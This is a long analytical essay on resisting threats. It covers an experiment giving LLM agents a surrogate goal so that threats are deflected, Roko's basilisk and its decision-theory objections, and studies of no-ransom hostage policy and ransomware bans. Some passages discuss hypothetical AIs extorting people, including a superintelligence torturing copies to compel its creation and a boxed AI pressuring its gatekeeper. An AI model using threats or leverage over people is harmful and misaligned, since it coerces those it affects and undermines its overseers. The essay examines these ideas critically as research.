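The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which were well out of date by 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, because a model that refuses everything already treats both kinds of threat alike. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers changed the basic prompt to get more varied responses to real threats and discourage the models from giving in to pointless ones.

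They sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. They report the squared difference between the model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one, averaged over the scenarios, rather than a success rate. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. With GPT-3.5, though, the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model so often refused to rewrite the threat.

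The researchers also checked whether the agents had started to care about burning money when nobody was threatening them. They used 1,216 additional scenarios, some deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money in it.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 points |
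| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without such reasoning | Over 10 points |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt didn't harm GPT-4's scores, but it made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of the tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. The researchers prefer the three-step method overall, because it matches the intended responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and has the fewest side effects.

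These experiments tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The surrogate was always burning money, so they also don't show whether an agent could learn to treat a pointless calculation as seriously as the torture of a copy. A threatener could copy the agent to find out how it would respond, but the copy would have to include whatever produces the surrogate goal. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a copy of the model would have the goal too. In the three-step method, the goal depends on the code and prompts around the model. Someone who stole only the model would find that it lacked the goal, and would threaten the owner's real interests instead.

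## Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described his fear that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known they could help to create it and hadn't done enough. Dr. Evil, the boxed AI's gatekeeper and Fred were all told what the threatener wanted, but this AI doesn't exist yet, so its target has to work out for herself what it would want and what it would do to her. The threat is also odd because the AI would no longer need help by the time it could punish anyone.

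LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* and RationalWiki's article of the same title, which is much more critical of LessWrong, disagree about how seriously readers took the argument but largely agree about what Roko wrote. At the time, the Singularity Institute hoped to build an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Roko suggested that this AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would make people give more and so improve the chances of a good outcome. Roko called the punishment "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

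*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* stresses that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI of this kind. He wasn't asking for donations. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates rather than more money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

Roko also proposed a cheap way for donors to protect themselves. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. He thought that a buyer who had firmly committed to donating the winnings would have done her share. When someone asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

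### The ban and the nightmares

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, and within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic. He claimed in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. A few months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of the ideas that led him to it. The name dates from 2011 and comes from a comparison with David Langford's story "BLIT", in which images called basilisks harm anyone who sees them.

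Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking of it, had immediately published it. He also worried that some variant of the idea might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He came to regard the deletion as a huge mistake. The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made the argument famous and hid the replies to it from the people who most needed them. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the site's editors wrote the article because frightened LessWrong readers were emailing them for help.

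In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 142 of 1,606 people (8.8 per cent) said they had felt anxious about the basilisk. Another 189 said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. A person can also be anxious about an argument without accepting it, and most commenters seem to have rejected Roko's reasoning from the start. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a later LessWrong post, the site's moderators still hear about once a month from a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it.

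### Four premises

For Roko's threat to have leverage over somebody alive today, four things have to be true:

1. The AI can reconstruct her accurately enough for the result to be a copy of her.
2. She should care what happens to the copy, or take seriously the possibility that she is the copy.
3. The AI gains from her having expected it to punish her, and this gives it a reason to do so.
4. She can foresee all this well enough for it to change what she does.

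Roko's argument needs copies of the decision maker only if she will be dead when the AI arrives. Some readers of *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog post by an outsider to LessWrong, commented that they didn't care about their clones, and the blogger pointed out that the AI could torture a living person directly. Someone who expects to live to see superintelligence therefore can't dismiss the threat just by being indifferent to copies.

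### Making the copy

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that the AI would need an enormous amount of information about a person who may have died centuries earlier, and that most of this information would be gone. A defender can answer that some people leave a lot behind, perhaps even a frozen brain, but this answer covers only those few people. If someone left only emails and forum posts, the AI would have to invent most of the copy, and it is hard to see why that person should regard the copy as herself.

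A commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* argued that the AI's ability to copy people undermines its motive. Roko's AI is supposed to be in a hurry to exist because people die every day that it doesn't. If it can accurately reconstruct the dead, it can bring those people back too, so the delay did much less harm than it seemed. If it can't, it will be torturing someone other than the person it meant to copy.

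This objection works against an AI that only wants to arrive sooner. But Roko's donors were also supposed to prevent a catastrophe after which there might be no friendly AI to bring anyone back, and an AI able to reconstruct the dead would still have that reason to want their money. Both objections are about what information survives and what the AI is trying to achieve, and don't depend on a decision theory.

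### Caring about the copy, or being it

How a copy could worry her depends on when its life begins. If the AI copies her as she was when she died and then tortures the copy, she can tell that she isn't the copy when she is deciding whether to donate. The threat can then move her only if she cares about the copy or thinks of its future as her own. But if the AI simulates the years in which she made her decision, and punishes the simulated woman for keeping her money, she may already be in the simulation, as Dave may be in the box. Under INDIFFERENCE, her chance of being simulated is one half if she is certain that the AI will run exactly one such simulation, and much lower if she doubts that it will run any.

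According to RationalWiki, Roko suggested that the AI might simulate people to predict what they would do and then punish the simulations, but he didn't argue that his readers might be simulated themselves.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes selfishness on behalf of a copy as baffling, and its author doesn't even identify with their own future self. A defender could reply that some people hope to survive death by having a computer run a scan of their brain. Somebody who would count that as survival can't easily disown the copy when the AI threatens to hurt it. The premise that people care selfishly about their copies may therefore hold for some people and not others, depending on their views about personal identity and what they care about, and choosing between CDT and FDT won't settle it.

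### Punishing people for the past

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the AI's supposed motive with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob and somehow knows the source code he will run. The code makes Bob do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave the money, though he has never spoken to her.

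If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails. Alice has already either left the money or not, and punishing her can't change that, so he would be wasting resources. She can see from his code that he wouldn't do it. A Bob who follows EDT has no reason to punish her either once he knows what she did, because he would learn nothing new about it by punishing her. An AI that follows CDT might rewrite itself to honour commitments, but like the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail, it would see no point in binding itself to influence something already fixed.

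So Roko's AI has to follow FDT or a similar theory, under which it can treat Alice's model of it as another instance of its own decision procedure. The defender's best reply is that this isn't far-fetched, because Roko was writing about an AI that people interested in such theories hoped to build, and many philosophers reject the standard view that rational players always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky accepts that most challenges to that view also weaken the simple objection that the future can't affect the past. The objection therefore depends on the assumption that the AI will reason causally or evidentially.

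Even an AI that honours policies has to ask whether the policy pays. Some invented figures show what this involves. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths would save about 100 lives by arriving a minute sooner. Suppose each person who gives everything brings it forward by a minute, and the AI considers torturing one person as bad as 25 deaths. Let *r* be the share of people who would give because they expected punishment. The policy of punishing the rest is worthwhile if

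100*r* > 25(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* has to be above one fifth. If nobody would give, the policy produces only torture. A general refusal therefore removes the motive, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky and Soares's Fiona is safe from a blackmailer who can predict her.

A defender can object that one woman's refusal hardly changes *r*. But an AI that can reconstruct her can also work out that the threat of punishment would never have moved her, so it gains nothing by including her in the policy. She doesn't need to follow FDT to see this. Unlike Fiona, who already has the letter, she chooses before the AI does, so her refusal can causally affect what it does. She remains exposed to an AI that has bound itself to punish everyone alike, and Roko's did threaten *all* potential donors who knew. Such an AI would be like the threatener who threatens everyone, except that it can't show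 its commitment to the people it wants to influence.

A simpler objection doesn't depend on decision theory. An ordinary blackmailer exists whether or not his victim gives in, but the basilisk exists only if somebody builds it. People who expected it to torture them would have good reason to build something else, and Yudkowsky said he would have done so. He also suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could cancel the effects of anything people had done in response to real blackmail, so that no blackmailer would profit.

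The usual reply is that somebody else might build the punishing AI. Each person would then be tempted to help to protect herself, though everyone would be better off if nobody did. One LessWrong commenter accepted that this has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but pointed out that the contributors would first have to settle on a machine that tortures people instead of one of the many that don't, which they have no obvious reason to do.

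### Telling a punisher from a bluffer

If Alice already expects Bob to punish her, he has everything he wanted from the threat, so he would rather save his resources than punish her. Yudkowsky thinks this is a serious obstacle even for an AI that follows a decision theory like his own. Punishing her is worthwhile only if she would not have expected it from a Bob who was going to let her off.

The figures above show how large that difference has to be. Suppose half of the people who think about the AI would give everything even if it were only bluffing. If it really is a punisher, the share rises to 0.5 + *e*, because some people can tell. For each person who thinks about it, being a punisher rather than a bluffer lets the AI save an extra 100*e* lives but does harm equivalent to 25(0.5 − *e*) deaths. These are equal when *e* is 0.1, so to break even, the AI would need people to be at least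 ten percentage points more likely to give to a real punisher than to a bluffer.

Alice can tell the difference because she has Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* compares a person trying to model a superintelligence to an ant trying to model a human. In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

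One worried LessWrong user replied that we can predict some things about minds far more capable than our own. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but she can be fairly sure that it would sooner give up a pawn than a queen. Similarly, the user argued, we might predict that a superintelligence will want to exist and will use whatever incentives help.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that we can know nothing about such an AI, but it doesn't solve the problem. A punisher and a bluffer both want to exist and to be feared, so a forecast based only on what the AI wants will be the same for both. Then *e* is zero, and the AI has no reason to carry out the threat. This objection holds even if the AI follows FDT, the theory that suits Roko's argument best.

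In an angry comment, Yudkowsky told Roko not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a reason to follow through. A target can protect herself by leaving the subject alone, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't already have committed itself, and it can never send her a messenger. If she has already worried about it for months, it may reassure her that she still doesn't have a copy of the AI's code.

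### Punishers with the opposite demand

Yudkowsky also said in the original discussion that one could just as well imagine an AI that might punish people who *had* helped Roko's AI, perhaps because the two were rivals. This is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that Pascal ignored gods who might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Roko accepted in 2020 that the objection applies to the basilisk.

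Let *a* be the probability that an AI will punish her for not helping and *b* the probability that one will punish her for helping. If both punishments are equally bad, with harm *H*, and helping costs her *C*, she should help only if

(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *C*.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the size of the punishment makes no difference. The worried user replied that they aren't equal. Roko's version is simpler and far better known, and an AI seems more likely to want people to help create it than to want them not to. Even a small difference between *a* and *b* matters because *H* could be enormous. Suppose *a* is one in a million, *b* is nine tenths of that, and the punishment is a hundred million times as bad as the burden of helping. The expected harm she avoids by helping is then ten times that burden.

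The objection therefore works alone only if the probabilities cancel almost exactly, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. But there are reasons to think that *b* isn't small compared with *a*. Helping one AI to exist makes its rivals less likely to exist, so any rival that used threats would have a reason to punish that help. An AI that wanted to discourage extortion might also punish people for giving in to it. She would also have to know which project to support and whether her money would bring about the AI she feared or a different one. If she doesn't know, she has no reason to think that *a* is larger than *b*.

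The same doubt could restrain the AI. RationalWiki's article suggests that the AI could never rule out being in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture people. A defender of the basilisk argument can also imagine a more powerful AI that rewards torture. These considerations apply under CDT, EDT and FDT alike, since followers of all three have to consider every punisher they think possible. How much weight they give each one depends on how they treat tiny probabilities of vast harms, as in Pascal's mugging.

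The objection from ignorance is much weaker when both parties are machines. A reader commenting on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with Yudkowsky that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists. Two AIs that could read each other's programs would be in Alice and Bob's position, and each could check whether the other was bluffing.

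## Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The slogan about "counterfactual terrorists" borrowed its wording from a US policy that began at a press conference in March 1973. Members of the terrorist group Black September had taken diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners including Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When asked about Sirhan, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage takers heard this on the news, and a few hours later they killed two Americans and a Belgian.

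Under its no-concessions policy, the US government won't pay terrorists or yield to them to free a hostage, but it doesn't stop families, companies or other governments from doing so. According to Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Nixon's answer to one question became this general rule. Brian Jenkins began studying hostage taking in the early 1970s for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and has been involved in cases that ended with a ransom.

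The US policy of refusing kidnappers' demands began mainly as a way to stay out of negotiations, rather than to deter kidnapping. When guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador to Brazil in 1969, the US government held that Brazil had to do whatever was necessary to get him back, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for him. US officials later defended the policy by arguing that nobody will bother to threaten someone who never gives in. The same argument supports refusing a blackmailer who predicts his target's answer. But a kidnapper can't run a copy of the US government, so he has to guess what it will do.

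### Lapan and Sandler's model

The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the order of moves. The government first decides how much to spend on making hostages harder to take. The terrorists then consider how likely they are to capture somebody and how likely the government is to give in, and they attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, hostages and a concession, or hostages and a refusal.

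Here is a simplified version of the terrorists' calculation, with letters and figures that aren't from the paper. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds in taking hostages and *g* the chance that the government then gives in. A concession is worth *M* to the terrorists, holding hostages and getting nothing is worth *K*, and a failed attack is worth *F*. Staying at home is worth zero, so they attack when

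*s* × [*gM* + (1 − *g*)*K*] + (1 − *s*)*F* > 0.

Suppose *M* is 100, *K* is −20, *F* is −50 and four attacks in five succeed. The terrorists then attack only if they think the government is more than 27 per cent likely to give in. The pledge can therefore deter them without convincing them completely. But if they think the pledge is empty, they will attack even if the government means it.

Now suppose the terrorists want publicity, so that holding hostages is worth 20 to them even if they get nothing else. They then expect to gain 6 from attacking even if they are certain the government will refuse, so the pledge doesn't deter them. Better protection can change this. If only three attacks in five succeed, terrorists who are certain of a refusal expect to lose 8, so they don't attack. Sandler and Arce point out that some fanatical groups gain even from a failed attack, because it advertises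 their cause or makes martyrs. If both *K* and *F* are positive, neither the pledge nor any amount of protection will deter them.

A government can also make the pledge sincerely and then break it. It doesn't know in advance whom the terrorists will capture, and if the hostages are valuable enough, refusing will be worse for it than giving in. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent, because the government no longer wants to follow it when the time comes. Sandler and Arce mention that Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974, and that the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. If the terrorists in the first example think that one capture in three would include hostages valuable enough to make the government give in, *g* is 33 per cent and they attack, even though the government would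 usually refuse.

In the model, the pledge never to negotiate works if four conditions hold: the terrorists believe it, the government knows beforehand how much harm a refusal could do, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on protection to stop them from taking hostages. Sandler and Arce think that each of these is doubtful in practice. (The last is especially demanding, since a government that could prevent every capture would never have to keep its pledge.) They add that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a severe penalty to keep it from breaking its word.

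### What one refusal is worth

A government that isn't bound to refuse may still do so because of what it expects to happen later. In a 1983 model by Sandler and two colleagues, terrorists use the government's past concessions to estimate what they are likely to get. Lapan and Sandler also considered the damage to a government's reputation when the game lasts several rounds.

Suppose conceding would do 30 units of harm in the present case and refusing would do 50. A government that considers only this case should concede. But if conceding will lead to further kidnappings, each doing at least 30 units of harm, the government should refuse if it expects, on average, more than two thirds of an extra kidnapping. If the hostages are a class of schoolchildren and refusing would do 300 units of harm, that threshold rises to nine extra kidnappings. Concern for its reputation can therefore give a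 government enough reason to refuse in ordinary cases but not in exceptional ones, which an ambitious kidnapper will look for.

The argument also depends on the government expecting more kidnappings. If everybody knew that there would be exactly ten, the government would have no reputation to protect in the tenth and would give in. Refusing in the ninth would then gain it nothing, and so on back to the first. But this reasoning fails because kidnappers don't know what sort of government they face. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that it never concedes, and that otherwise it refuses half the time. They should raise that 20 per cent to 33 per cent after one refusal, but lower it to zero after one concession. So an ordinary government has a reason to act like one that never concedes while there are still kidnappings to come, and a single exposed deal can damage its reputation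 more than a single refusal improves it.

The United States has never made it fully clear to kidnappers that it will not pay. The Reagan administration secretly sent arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released, and kidnappers there took more people while it was doing so. Jenkins lists other reasons for confusion. The United States exchanges prisoners in wartime, allows private ransoms, and, at least until September 2001, did not oppose hijackers' demands to land elsewhere. Americans may see why these cases differ, but a kidnapper may conclude only that somebody usually pays.

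### Three countries and an early verdict

In 1972, the State Department asked RAND to study hostage negotiations, and Latin America soon provided a crude comparison between giving in to kidnappers and refusing them. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, all within about a year and a half. Uruguay refused such demands, and its guerrillas, the Tupamaros, killed an American adviser and kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making any demand. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas there demanded ransoms from companies instead, and the amounts rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

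By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. The RAND researchers thought this was mainly because the governments had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally, and found no persuasive evidence that refusing concessions deterred anyone. Three countries are too few to settle the question, particularly as Argentina had different policies for its government and its companies. But Brazil's experience does suggest that concessions invite larger demands, and Jenkins thinks the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters kidnappers.

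Later figures don't show an obvious effect either. Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, an average of only about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, though the data for 1993 are missing. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356. They were mostly criminal gangs after cash, and they didn't care whether it came from Washington or from an employer.

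### Measuring the effect of concessions

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a more sophisticated method, a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. It treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can jump at certain dates, and estimates from the data when the jumps happened and how big they were. They then examined how much the rate depended on the terrorists' earlier success in winning concessions.

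They compared the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say publicly that they refuse to pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay, which they called the "Concessionaires". Jenkins gives their figures for the percentage of cases that ended in a concession.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1 | 10.7 |
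| United Kingdom | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Concessionaires | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Brandt and colleagues estimated that terrorists' successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978. From 2001 to 2013, concessions raised the median rate of kidnapping by 80 per cent for the European Union and 72 per cent for the Concessionaires, while the United States and Britain avoided an 87 per cent increase by refusing to make concessions. They also found that killing terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

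This is the best evidence that refusal works, but the groups differed less in practice than their labels imply. The Concessionaires made concessions in less than a quarter of cases, 13 percentage points more often than the Americans. Eight of the ten also belong to the European Union, so the two groups' results aren't independent evidence. Some of the increase may also have been due to geography. Jenkins points out that during these years al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

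### Counting the hostages

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The institute used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were on the list. The list included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Britain refuses to pay ransoms and France has often paid them, but the two countries have about the same population and had almost the same number of citizens taken hostage.

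The count doesn't account for how many citizens of each country were in places where they could be kidnapped. If there were twice as many Britons as French in Iraq and Yemen, equal totals would mean that each Briton was half as likely to be taken. New America thinks that instability in such countries drives most kidnapping, and that kidnappers seldom single out particular nationalities. Loertscher and Milton, who studied jihadist kidnappings for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2015, also concluded that victims were often taken because of where they happened to be.

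The policy makes much more difference after hostages are captured. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33 per cent of the Britons and 25 per cent of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. Jenkins cautions that refusing to pay is only part of the explanation, because jihadists also had reasons to kill Americans for revenge. New America notes that 12 of the 16 French hostages who died did so after France took a harder line in 2010. These deaths don't cleanly isolate the effect of the policy, because five of the 12 were connected with attempted or threatened rescues, and France still paid some ransoms.

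Both studies could be partly right. If a kidnapper in the Sahara takes any Westerner and discovers the passport afterwards, a French ransom will encourage him to take more Westerners. Payments would then increase the total number of kidnappings without increasing the French share, and New America's comparison between countries would miss the effect. The American refusal would also lose most of its power to deter. In the earlier example, the terrorists attacked if they were more than 27 per cent likely to get a concession. Suppose 40 per cent of the Westerners within reach come from countries that always pay. The kidnappers will attack, and the Americans they catch will gain nothing from their government's policy.

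Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) describes the argument that if governments refused together, they would remove the incentive to take hostages. It also notes the claim that millions of euros from France, Germany and Spain helped al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa. But each government is tempted to pay for its own citizens and rely on others to refuse.

### Lives saved and lives lost

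Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough estimate of how refusal affects the number of deaths. According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. The estimate assumes that the whole gap is due to policy and that Brandt and colleagues are right that concessions would have meant 87 per cent more kidnappings. For every 100 Americans kidnapped under the refusal policy, 47 die. If the United States had conceded, there would have been 187 kidnappings and about 22 deaths.

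On these assumptions, refusing to pay prevents kidnappings but leads to more deaths. It would have to cut kidnappings by about three quarters to keep deaths from rising. The result changes if jihadists kill Americans mostly for reasons other than the refusal to pay. If refusing raises a hostage's chance of being killed from 12 per cent to only 20 per cent, the policy saves lives, with 20 deaths instead of 22. The calculation also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with the ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. New America replies that kidnapping Westerners was only a minor source of income for a group like ISIS, and that governments have other ways to cut off its funds.

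Nobody can observe the kidnappings that a policy prevented, and with so few cases a year, other changes could easily hide a real effect. Researchers often don't know whether somebody paid, and a reported rescue may have been a negotiated release. Kidnappers may also stop because the police have caught them, which Jenkins considers the most powerful influence. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, sometimes with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping is fairly uncommon there because kidnappers are likely to go to prison.

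He concludes that there is little historical evidence that refusal reduces kidnappings. He calls the findings of Brandt and colleagues robust, but thinks other circumstances that may have affected them need a much closer look. He would still keep the policy because it denies terrorists money, protects the courts from having to release prisoners, and leaves foreign policy to elected officials.

### Forbidding people to pay

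A government can also try to stop everyone else from paying. Schelling half-seriously proposed locking up the victim's family. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect according to Jenkins. He thinks such laws may just lead people to negotiate in secret, and that many would find it repugnant to prosecute someone for trying to save a relative.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays, has revived the idea of refusing to pay ransoms. In July 2025, the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure from paying, so that criminals would have less reason to attack hospitals, councils and schools. Other businesses would have to notify the government if they intended to pay. North Carolina and Florida had already barred their public bodies from paying.

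A ban of this kind is easier to enforce than one on families, because a council keeps accounts and can't easily hide a ransom. But Argentina's experience suggests that criminals will turn to businesses that can still pay. And if criminals expect ministers to make an exception once patients start dying, the ban gives them a reason to choose hospitals.

Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. A victim who pays to prevent this can't check that the gang has deleted its copy. When police took over the systems of the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid. The chance that the harm happens despite compliance, *q* in the bank manager's formula, may therefore be high for stolen data. This is a good reason to refuse, even for a victim who has no reputation to think about.

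### A record and a prediction

Someone who cites governments as her model for refusing a threat against a copy is relying on a policy that may not deter kidnappers. But several of the reasons for doubting that it deters them come from the circumstances of kidnapping, and some of those reasons don't apply to copies.

A government has to show kidnappers that it will refuse to pay, which it does by letting hostages die. Some kidnappers still won't know its policy. Jenkins attributes 18 of the 356 kidnappings to remote tribal groups or individuals, who are unlikely to have known American policy. A threatener who can run a copy of his target can find out whether she would refuse without a record of past refusals, so a policy of refusal can protect her the first time anyone considers threatening her. It can also protect her in a case that will never recur, where a government concerned only with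 its reputation would give in.

A target can't bluff a threatener who predicts her accurately. A government that would yield for a class of schoolchildren can still deter kidnappers who believe its public statements. An accurate predictor would discover that the government would yield, and could try one simulated hostage after another to find which ones would work. To be safe from such a threatener, the target must be willing to refuse even in the worst case he can create. The United States and Israel have both yielded when the case was bad enough.

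### Whose life is at stake

Officials who keep a promise not to give in to kidnappers seldom suffer for it themselves. When Nixon refused to give in, men in Khartoum died as a result. In the early 1970s, many American diplomats thought that if their government sent them to dangerous countries, it should take some responsibility for getting them back.

A selfish diplomat could still favour the policy before he left home if it made kidnappings rare enough to reduce his overall chance of dying, even though he would be worse off under it as a hostage. Dr. Evil didn't weigh that risk when he fitted his lock, because he was certain that any torture would happen to somebody else. When a threat works through identity, the person who has to keep the promise may also be the hostage, which makes refusal harder to sustain than it is for a minister in a distant capital.

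Fred, whom the aliens tried to coerce by torturing simulated strangers, is much more like the minister. He is safe himself, but he cares about the hostages and has to weigh them against the people his surrender would harm. Counting the lives saved and lost is directly relevant to his decision, and the count could just as easily favor giving in.

### Other people who might pay

Kidnappers in Argentina could switch from the government to the companies, and those in the Sahara could make up for an American refusal with a French ransom. A threatener who copies one particular person to make her doubt who she is can't switch targets as easily, because nobody else has reason to wonder whether they are that copy. If she refuses, he can only try to extort people who care about her by threatening the copy, or start again with a copy of someone else. His effort therefore depends on her answer more than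 a kidnapper's usually does, which strengthens her refusal.

Simulated strangers are more like the Westerners kidnapped in the Sahara. The aliens could send the same videos to every planet whose inhabitants care about simulations, and one planet that gave in would make up for those that refused. A single target's policy does little against such a threatener, so the targets again need to refuse together. This may be easier for computer programs than for governments, because a thousand running instances of one program will all respond alike to the same message, and none will secretly give in while the others refuse.

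### Cheap hostages

Kidnappers may fail to capture hostages, they have to guard and feed the people they do capture, and the police or the army may come after them. Someone who makes simulated hostages on his own computer avoids nearly all of this. His attempt to take hostages always succeeds, so *s* is 1 in the terrorists' formula. If a concession is still worth 100 to him and a refusal loses him only 1 in wasted computing, he should make the threat whenever he thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the target will give in, compared with 27 per cent for the terrorists in the first example.

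So a reputation for usually refusing, which might be enough to discourage kidnappers, would barely deter the threatener here. The target would have to convince the threatener that she was about 99 per cent certain to refuse. This difference weakens the analogy most, and it removes the influence that Jenkins thinks matters most, because the police are unlikely to find the computer. A target who can harm the threatener in return, as Yudkowsky proposed to do by resetting the boxed AI, can raise the threshold for a worthwhile threat again.

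On the other hand, terrorists often gain from taking hostages even when nobody pays. They get publicity, recruits, revenge, or a shield against bombing, and these gains explain much of the kidnapping that continues despite refusal. Torturing a copy in private brings none of these gains. Lapan and Sandler's pledge works best against a threatener who wants only a concession, as long as he believes it.

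Finally, a government that pays usually gets the hostage back and can see that it has. Kidnappers want the next government to pay too, and the release rates for continental Europeans suggest that most of them free the hostage once they receive a ransom. A target who gives in to save a simulated person usually can't check that the person was spared, just as a company that pays a ransomware gang to delete its stolen files can't check that they were deleted, so she has less reason to give in.
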